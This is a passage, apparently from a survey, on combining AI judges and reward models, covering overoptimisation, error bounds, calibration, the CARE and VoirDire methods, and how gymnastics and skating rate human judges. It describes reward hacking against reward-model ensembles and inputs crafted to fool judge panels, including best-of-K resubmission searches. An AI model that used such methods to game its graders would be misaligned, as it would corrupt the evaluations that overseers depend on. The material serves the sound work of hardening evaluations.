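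Most of that gain came from avoiding strange responses. Picking the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's score, gave an accuracy of 80.3 per cent. On the harder reasoning tasks, this penalty alone reached 22.1 per cent, and adding the reward model's score reduced that to 11.0. Choosing the most ordinary response works if ordinary responses are often right, but it can't find a rare and excellent one. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method for penalising all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model was likely to be wrong about them.

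Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at one stage of training can make overoptimisation worse at the next. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data, with increasingly strong penalties for departing from the original model. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of three small reward models. Their measure of accumulated damage rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They propose that this happens because cautious training makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models.

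This is weak evidence. Three results would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. The paper measures variety by the randomness of the models' word choices, which was almost identical in the three versions before the second stage, and this counts against the explanation. The ensemble's rescaled score was also below the rescaled accuracy most of the time, whereas overoptimisation would produce the opposite. The study varied how cautiously the developers trained the model, not how they combined the reward models' scores, so it doesn't count directly against the minimum or the penalised rule.

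### Responses crafted to fool a judge

People can also look for a judge's errors on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that inputs crafted to fool one open model also fooled other open models 50 to 63 per cent of the time and leading models 22 to 35 per cent. It also reports that mixed panels of five to seven models cut the success rate to between 10 and 27 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* adds that panels from a single model family help much less, because their members make the same errors.

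If each attempt to manipulate a panel has a 10 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88 per cent. A benchmark that allows unlimited resubmissions and counts only the best score therefore lets contestants run a best-of-K search against its panel. Limiting the number of submissions protects the judges in a way that no aggregation rule can.

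### How much error a search can find

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out in August 2026 which part of a panel's error a search can exploit. For candidate response $a$ to a given prompt, they write judge $j$'s score as

$$r_j(a)=q(a)+c_j+e_j(a).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the true quality and $c_j$ is the judge's general leniency on this prompt, which does not affect the ranking of the candidates. The error $e_j(a)$ varies between responses and averages zero over the candidates.

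Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error of the mean of $n$ judges then has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges. If the judges are equally lenient, the average variance among their scores for one response, which measures their disagreement, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho).$$

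The variance of the panel's mean and the disagreement among its judges add up to $\sigma^2$, so if each judge's accuracy stays the same, less disagreement means that more of the error survives averaging. With four judges and $\sigma=1$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.625 in the panel's mean and 0.375 in the disagreement. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.925 and 0.075, so the panel looks more consistent but is easier to exploit.

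The next step is to ask how large an error a search can expect to find. Let $z_k$ be the error of the panel's mean on candidate $k$, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any positive number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k z_k\bigr]\;\le\;\frac1t\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t z_k}\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{t v}{2}.$$

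The first step works because the exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all the exponentials, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. The right-hand side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount, apart from the judges' average leniency. The winner's true quality is on average at most twice this amount below the best candidate's. The table gives the bound on the excess score for $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

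| Candidates | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| 65,536 | 4.71 | 3.72 | 3.33 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and squaring that number raises it by only 41 per cent. But it keeps growing without limit as candidates are added, while adding judges can lower it only to a limit. An unlimited panel with 256 candidates has the same bound as one judge with 16.

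The actual damage can be much smaller than the bound. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the winner's excess score was at most 56 per cent of its bound, and the loss of quality was at most 12 per cent of its bound.

If the assumption about large errors fails, however, the damage can be much larger. If the judge that overrates one response in 1,000 does so by 8 points, the variance of its error is only 0.064. For 1,000 candidates, the formula then gives a limit of 0.94 points, but the largest error among them averages about 5 points. An organiser who estimates the variance from typical responses may never have seen the errors that a search will find. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the variance alone doesn't guarantee the limit.

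### The same rules on real judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested six aggregation rules on five real judges. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the answer that the panel scored highest for each problem counted as its choice. About 3 per cent of the answers were right.

| Rule | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5 |
| CARE, a rule that tries to correct for hidden common causes of the scores | 9.2 |
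| Mean | 10.0 |
| Minimum | 10.8 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8 |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 10.8 |

The mean differs from the three rules at the bottom by one problem out of 120. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer for 36.7 per cent of the problems. Across all possible panels, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The choice of rule made no detectable difference, though the test was too small to exclude a moderate one.

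### An error that the scores can't reveal

A cleverer rule might seem able to find the shared error and subtract it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone don't contain the necessary information. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score stays the same:

$$\bigl(q(a)+h(a)\bigr)+c_j+\bigl(e_j(a)-h(a)\bigr)=q(a)+c_j+e_j(a).$$

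The disagreements between judges also stay the same. One set of scores therefore fits many combinations of true quality and shared error, and no calculation on the scores can distinguish between them.

Suppose a model in training begins to write longer summaries, and every judge scores them four points higher than before. The summaries may be four points better, or all the judges may be overrating them by four points because they are longer. Scores of 9, 9 and 9 are equally consistent with a summary that deserves 9 and one that deserves 5.

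The proof allows for rules that make further assumptions. Balasubramanian and colleagues' Ising rule, for example, assumes a particular form for the dependence between votes. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that a reward can be badly wrong only where reward estimates or human annotators disagree, and discounts it there. In small simulated tasks, this reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6 per cent. Singha's assumption fails in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where every reward model in the ensemble favoured overlong summaries.

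## Checking judges against an outside standard

No calculation on a panel's scores can reveal an error that all its judges share. Finding such an error requires other information, usually an outside standard such as an expert's reference score or an answer that a program can check. Knowing that two versions of a text are equally good also helps, even if nobody knows how good they are.

### How gymnastics rates its judges

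A gymnast's execution score starts at 10, and judges take off points for faults listed in the sport's Code of Points. In principle, every routine therefore has a correct score. The international gymnastics federation (FIG) uses outside panels and video reviews to estimate that score for some routines, and calls the estimate a control score.

*Judging the Judges: Evaluating the Performance of International Gymnastics Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) provides the statistics for the program the FIG uses to rate its judges. The paper uses about 118,000 marks from 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016.

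Comparing judges by their average error would be unfair to those who mark weaker gymnasts. A poor routine calls for more deductions than a nearly flawless one, so there are more to get wrong, and judges can interpret some of them differently. How much error is normal also depends on the apparatus. Mercier told Olympics.com in 2023 that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is normal on a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but that giving a vault 9.5 instead of 9.1 is "an outrageous difference".

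The program therefore divides each error by the typical error for that apparatus or discipline and that level of performance. If judge $j$ gives performance $p$ the mark $s_{pj}$ and the control score is $c_p$, the scaled error and the judge's overall marking score over $n$ performances are

$$m_{pj}=\frac{s_{pj}-c_p}{\hat\sigma_d(c_p)},\qquad M_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}m_{pj}^2}.$$

The typical error $\hat\sigma_d(c_p)$ comes from a curve fitted to past marks in discipline $d$, with a minimum of 0.05 points. Suppose it is 0.3 for a routine worth 7.5 and 0.1 for one worth 9.5. A judge who marks both 0.3 too high has scaled errors of 1 and 3 and a marking score of 2.24. A judge who is off by 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second has a marking score of 1, which is typical, and a perfect judge would have 0.

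Squaring the errors makes large mistakes count heavily. It also means a judge who is always slightly too strict can get the same marking score as an erratic one, although only the strict judge's marks are easy to correct.

*Judging the Judges: A General Framework for Evaluating the Performance of International Sports Judges* (2018) notes that other researchers had found that errors in court decisions and wine tasting depend on what is being judged. AI benchmarks need to allow for this whenever their judges score different sets of answers, for example because of recusal. Otherwise the judge whose answers are hardest to score looks the worst.

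### When the reference comes from the panel

The FIG does not have an accurate control score for every routine, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median mark instead. They included marks from reference judges, senior officials and later reviews where these existed, but most of the marks came from the panel itself.

Suppose a routine deserves 8.5. Two of seven judges see a fault worth 0.3 points and give 8.5, while the other five miss it and give 8.8. The median is 8.8, so the program records an error of 0.3 for each of the two judges who were right and no error for the other five. Comparing judges with the panel's median can identify careless judges and many biased ones, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the panel makes.

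Hand-picked experts don't necessarily solve the problem. The FIG gave reference judges more power than ordinary judges, but Mercier and Heiniger found them no more accurate overall and recommended that the FIG stop giving them extra power. The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the reference judges, though. A typical panel had five ordinary judges and two reference judges, so a fault that only the reference judges noticed would have counted against them.

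Mercier and Heiniger warn that control scores, even from a separate review, may be biased if the people who set them know who the judges were and what marks they gave. Reviewers therefore shouldn't see the original marks, and people who write reference answers for AI judges shouldn't see the judges' verdicts.

### Who chooses the judges

Ratings are most useful for deciding who judges next time, so it matters who makes that decision. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased judges for events such as the Olympics, while skating's national federations chose the most biased ones.

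Judges seem to respond to these incentives. Ski jumping judges were less nationalistic at lesser competitions, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics, while skating judges were more nationalistic at lesser competitions, perhaps under pressure from their federations. Tim Gerber, a former national-level skater in the United States, told BuzzFeed News that a country will replace a judge who does something it doesn't like.

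Judges may also feel pressure to blend in. *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, by Cheng and Gonzalez, cites Lee's (2008) suggestion that judges avoid unusual marks because those who stray far from the panel don't get further assignments. Skating judges could feel both pressures, neither of which rewards accuracy, and help their compatriots only as far as they can without standing out.

Like a national federation, a developer whose models are competing on a benchmark shouldn't choose the judges. An independent organiser can still choose badly by keeping the judges that agree most with one another, since that may select for shared errors.

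### What skating decided in 2026, and what it didn't

Skating has begun to give its central body more control over who judges. In June 2026, four months after the disputed Olympic ice dance final, the ISU (2026) announced a system that rates judges on accuracy, consistency and fairness. It uses three seasons of marks from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. The ISU developed it with Maelstrom, which appears to be Mercier's company.

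Other ideas from the same year have gone less far:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Using the ratings to appoint World Championships judges | Decided, starting in the 2026/27 season |
| Using them for other major events | Planned for later seasons |
| A head of officials for figure skating | Emilie Billow appointed in July 2026 |
| Computer vision as an aid to judges | Announced for the following season |
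| Computer vision as part of the official score | A possibility |
| Appeals against scores | Proposed by coaches and skaters, with no commitment from the ISU |
| Major structural changes to the sport | None before 2030, with any later reforms to be announced by 2028 |

Billow's role covers the education, evaluation and performance management of officials, according to the ISU. The ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) describes the plans for computer vision and says the system has had two years of behind-the-scenes development with cameras.

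The value of the ratings depends on what the ISU compares the marks with. In notes on Maelstrom's presentation, posted in the skating forum thread *ISU Congress 2026*, cocteautwin (2026) reports that the system will include experts' opinions from 2026/27 because a judge who disagrees with the rest of the panel is sometimes right. cocteautwin also reports that 15 to 20 of the 51 Olympic judges showed significant bias towards their own country. A spectator's notes are weak evidence, but expert review would address the main weakness of a rating based on the median.

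Appeals would provide an outside check on individual decisions. Broken Ice's *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* explains that skaters can currently protest only against arithmetic errors, even if officials have misidentified an element. Carol Lane, an ice dance coach, described a spin that officials had rated one level too low. An official later agreed it was a mistake, but nothing could be done.

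Lane proposes one challenge per programme. An independent panel elsewhere would see only the disputed element, so the rest of the performance couldn't influence its decision. The skating analyst Jackie Wong worries that teams might ask for too many reviews. Skaters also have no reason to challenge a mistake in their favour, so appeals would correct only the scores that are too low. Lane's proposal concerns technical decisions, so it wouldn't have settled the argument over the judges' marks in the ice dance final.

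### Calibration on known answers

AI judges are easier to test than human judges, because an organiser can give them thousands of items with known answers. Calibration here means measuring a judge's errors on these items and using those errors to correct its later scores.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers in a test set and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 73 per cent of a new model's answers. If $\pi$ is the share that is really correct, then

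$$0.95\,\pi+0.40\,(1-\pi)=0.73,$$

which gives $\pi=0.60$. Without calibration, the judge's leniency would have added 13 percentage points to the model's score.

The correction needs a fair amount of data. If the 40 per cent figure comes from only 50 wrong answers, it has a standard error of about 7 points, and this alone gives the corrected score a standard error of about 5 points.

The correction also assumes that the judge finds every model's mistakes equally convincing. Suppose a second model is also right 60 per cent of the time, but the judge accepts 60 per cent of its wrong answers. The judge then accepts 81 per cent of all its answers, and the same correction puts its accuracy at 75 per cent instead of 60. A model trained to please the judge is likely to make convincing mistakes, so organisers should measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

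Panels need calibrating as a whole, by checking their combined verdicts against known answers, because the judges' individual error rates don't show how often they err together. If three judges each accept 20 per cent of wrong answers, their majority accepts about 10 per cent when they err independently but 20 per cent when they always err together.

Choosing judges by their test results partly selects for luck. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the best of them will score about 86 per cent on a test of 100 items. Testing the chosen judge on new items gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

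### Estimating error rates without answers

Known answers are expensive for tasks that only experts can mark. The Dawid–Skene method tries to do without them by estimating the answers and the judges' error rates together:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Count how often each judge gives each verdict when the guessed truth is "good" and when it is "bad".
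3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be good, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

If $\theta_j(y,x)$ is the estimated probability that judge $j$ gives the verdict $x$ when the truth is $y$, the third step uses

$$P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;P(y)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\theta_j(y,x_j).$$

Multiplying the probabilities treats the judges' errors as independent given the correct answer. If they are independent, the method can work well, because a judge that often disagrees with several others is probably unreliable.

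Suppose that two of three judges, A and B, pass any long summary. Of 100 summaries, 50 are good, 30 are bad and short, and 20 are bad and long. A and B are wrong only about the 20 bad, long ones, and judge C is always right.

| Summaries | Number | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bad and short | 30 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Bad and long | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

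The majority passes the 20 bad, long summaries, so the method starts by treating them as good. A and B then appear to be right every time and C 80 per cent of the time, which is the reverse of the truth. When the method recalculates the answers with these rates, it rates the 20 summaries as certainly good and stops.

More summaries of the same kind wouldn't help, because the false solution fits the votes perfectly. The true error rates fit worse because, if A and B passed bad summaries independently, they would both pass about 8 of the 50 bad ones, not 20. The method therefore selects the explanation in which A and B made no mistakes.

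A few outside checks would correct this, because an expert who read several of the 20 disputed summaries would find that C was right each time.

### Modelling hidden causes with CARE

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, drop the assumption that judges err independently. They treat each score as a result of the answer's true quality, hidden influences such as length or style, and the judge's own noise. Their method for scores on a continuous scale works as follows:

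1. Calculate which judges' scores are still related after allowing for all the other judges' scores.
2. Split this pattern into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden causes that affect many judges.
3. Work out how strongly each judge responds to each hidden cause.
4. Decide which hidden cause is quality.
5. Weight the judges according to how strongly they respond to it.

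In symbols, the first step estimates the precision matrix $\Theta$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. The second step writes it as

$$\Theta=S-L ,$$

where $S$ has few non-zero entries off its diagonal and holds the direct links, and $L$ has low rank, meaning that it needs only a few patterns to describe it. Two judges that are near copies should show up in $S$, while a taste for long answers across the panel should show up in $L$.

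For votes and other discrete verdicts, a second version of CARE sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then estimates how judges vote on each combination of traits, such as good and long or bad and short, from how the three groups' verdicts vary together.

The fourth step is the weak point because CARE normally assumes that quality is whatever causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. This is plausible when some answers are excellent and others terrible. But if several strong models write answers of similar quality and very different lengths, the strongest shared cause may well be length, and CARE would then reward longer answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest two other ways to identify quality: using a small set of human-rated answers, or choosing the cause that affects the judges most evenly. The second method could also mistake length for quality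 if all the judges favor longer answers.

The proof for continuous scores also requires the judges' links to quality to be orthogonal to their links to length, which means that if each judge's two links are multiplied together, the products must add up to zero. When every judge rewards quality, some must therefore reward length and others penalise it. The proof still holds for small departures from this condition, but a real panel may depart from it by a lot. Four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly preferred Markdown formatting.

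Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent on 12 public datasets, but it did not help in Afrin and Shihab's small test on school mathematics.

### Changing the surface with VoirDire

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, November 2026) obtains the missing information by experiment. It changes a feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its quality and measures how the scores change. The name comes from the questioning of potential jurors before a trial.

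An AI assistant suggests surface features that might sway the judges, such as formatting, wordiness or the order of two answers. A program then adds markup or swaps the answers, or a language model rewrites the text. The model may, for example, have to cut repetition but keep every claim and number. Automatic checks discard rewrites that break these rules. The same judges score the original and the changed version.

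Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the judges' scores for one pair. VoirDire averages the products of these changes over all pairs to form a matrix $\bar G$, which records how strongly the judges react and which of them react together. It then adjusts each list of scores $x$:

$$\bar G=\operatorname{average}\bigl(\Delta\Delta^{\top}\bigr),\qquad \tilde x=x-\alpha\,\frac{\bar G x}{\lambda_{\max}(\bar G)} .$$

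Here $\lambda_{\max}(\bar G)$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the sensitive part to remove. The final step chooses weights for the judges so that the combined score differs between answers but changes little when an answer's surface features change.

Suppose padding an answer adds 2 points to judge A's score and 1 point to judge B's. A padded answer that deserves 5 gets 7 from A and 6 from B, while a concise answer that deserves 6 gets 6 from both. The mean ranks the padded answer higher, by 6.5 to 6. Doubling B's score and subtracting A's cancels the effect of padding. This gives the padded answer 5 and the concise answer 6, which ranks them correctly. With $\alpha=1$, VoirDire finds this combination, apart from a change of scale.

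If the two judges have independent random errors of equal size, the corrected combination's random error is about three times as large as the mean's. A lower $\alpha$ leaves some of the bias but adds less random error.

The method also relies on the judges reacting differently to padding. If padding added one point to both scores, no weighting of the two judges could separate it from quality, because only subtracting one score from the other would remove its effect, and that would remove the information about quality too. But the experiment would still have measured the bias, so the organiser could subtract it directly or remove the padding before judging.

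### What the two methods gained

Shin and Sala compared VoirDire with CARE and simpler rules on 12 datasets. The table shows five of them, with the better of CARE's two versions where both were tested. The numbers for the first two datasets are average errors, so lower is better. The numbers for the other three are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
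| Yelp (error) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 (error) | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| RewardBench 2 (% correct) | 59.6 | 60.5 | 65.8 |
| CivilComments (% correct) | 71.5 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| MT-Bench (% correct) | 61.3 | 59.4 | 62.4 |

VoirDire came first on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its headline gains over the best competing method are a 26.8 per cent reduction in error and a 5.3 percentage point increase in accuracy. The 26.8 per cent figure comes from Yelp alone. On the other five datasets with continuous scores, VoirDire reduced error by between 2.5 and 4.9 per cent. (CARE's paper also gives 26.8 per cent as its maximum, but VoirDire's figure is measured against CARE.)

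The comparison may slightly favor VoirDire. The pairs of texts can be made without correct answers, but Shin and Sala used a labeled validation set to choose which surface changes to include and how strongly to correct for them. CARE is designed to work without labels.

All the judges were also small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Leading models make fewer errors, so a panel of them might benefit less from better weighting. Replacing weak judges may therefore improve a panel more than reweighting them would.

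VoirDire's main assumption is that its changes don't affect an answer's quality. If a rewrite makes an answer harder to follow, good judges will lower their scores, and the method will treat their attention to clarity as a bias to remove. Automatic checks can confirm that the numbers in a text are unchanged, but not that its argument is still as clear. The method also corrects only for features that someone thought to vary. If all the judges trust invented citations, changing the formatting won't reveal that bias.

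### Faults in the standard itself

A reference answer can be wrong, and then it favours judges that make the same mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of the references in a test with two possible verdicts are wrong. A judge that is right 98 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the references, will score about 93 per cent. A judge that is right only 95 per cent of the time will score 100 per cent if its errors are exactly those in the references. This is a particular danger when an AI model wrote the references and a related model is among the judges.

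Experts can also share the panel's tastes. Mercier and Heiniger note that nearly all international gymnastics judges are former gymnasts, so reference judges from the same background may value the same things. Human annotators can partly correct for the tastes of AI judges, since the annotators in Soumik's test preferred Markdown much less strongly than the AI judges did. Calibrating against those annotators would remove most of the AI judges' preference for Markdown, but not the part that the annotators share.

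Judges may also behave better when a test decides their future. The ski jumping judges Zitzewitz studied apparently hid some of their nationalism in lesser competitions, so their record there would understate their bias at the Olympics. An AI judge can also do well on a test because the items and their answers were in its training data. Mixing new, unpublished test items into ordinary work makes both problems less likely, if the judge can't tell which items are tests.

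The hardest problem is that people may need judges for tasks that don't have checkable answers. A judge that can spot a wrong sum may still overrate a fluent essay. In Kohli's study, for example, the best single judge differed between datasets. Good results in mathematics are therefore a weak reason to trust a judge on legal advice.

### Checking a sample of the real work

The safest test set is a random sample of the answers that the panel judges. Suppose a panel gives 10,000 answers from one model an average of 7.8 out of 10. Experts score 100 of them without seeing the panel's scores, and average 0.6 points lower than the panel did on the same answers. The corrected average is then 7.2. If the gaps between the experts' and the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the correction is 0.15.

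This correction removes an error that every judge shares, even if its cause is unknown, as long as the experts don't share it. But it corrects only the model's average, not the scores of individual answers. Comparing two models requires a sample from each. With samples of 100, the difference between their corrected averages has a standard error of about 0.21 points, which is too large to distinguish models only a tenth of a point apart.

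Experts find more errors per hour if they concentrate on answers the judges disagree about. At the error rates of Kohli's panel on MNLI, an expert would need about three checks to find one error among the items where the judges disagreed, and about 11 among the unanimous ones. The unanimous items still need checking, because errors that every judge makes appear only there.
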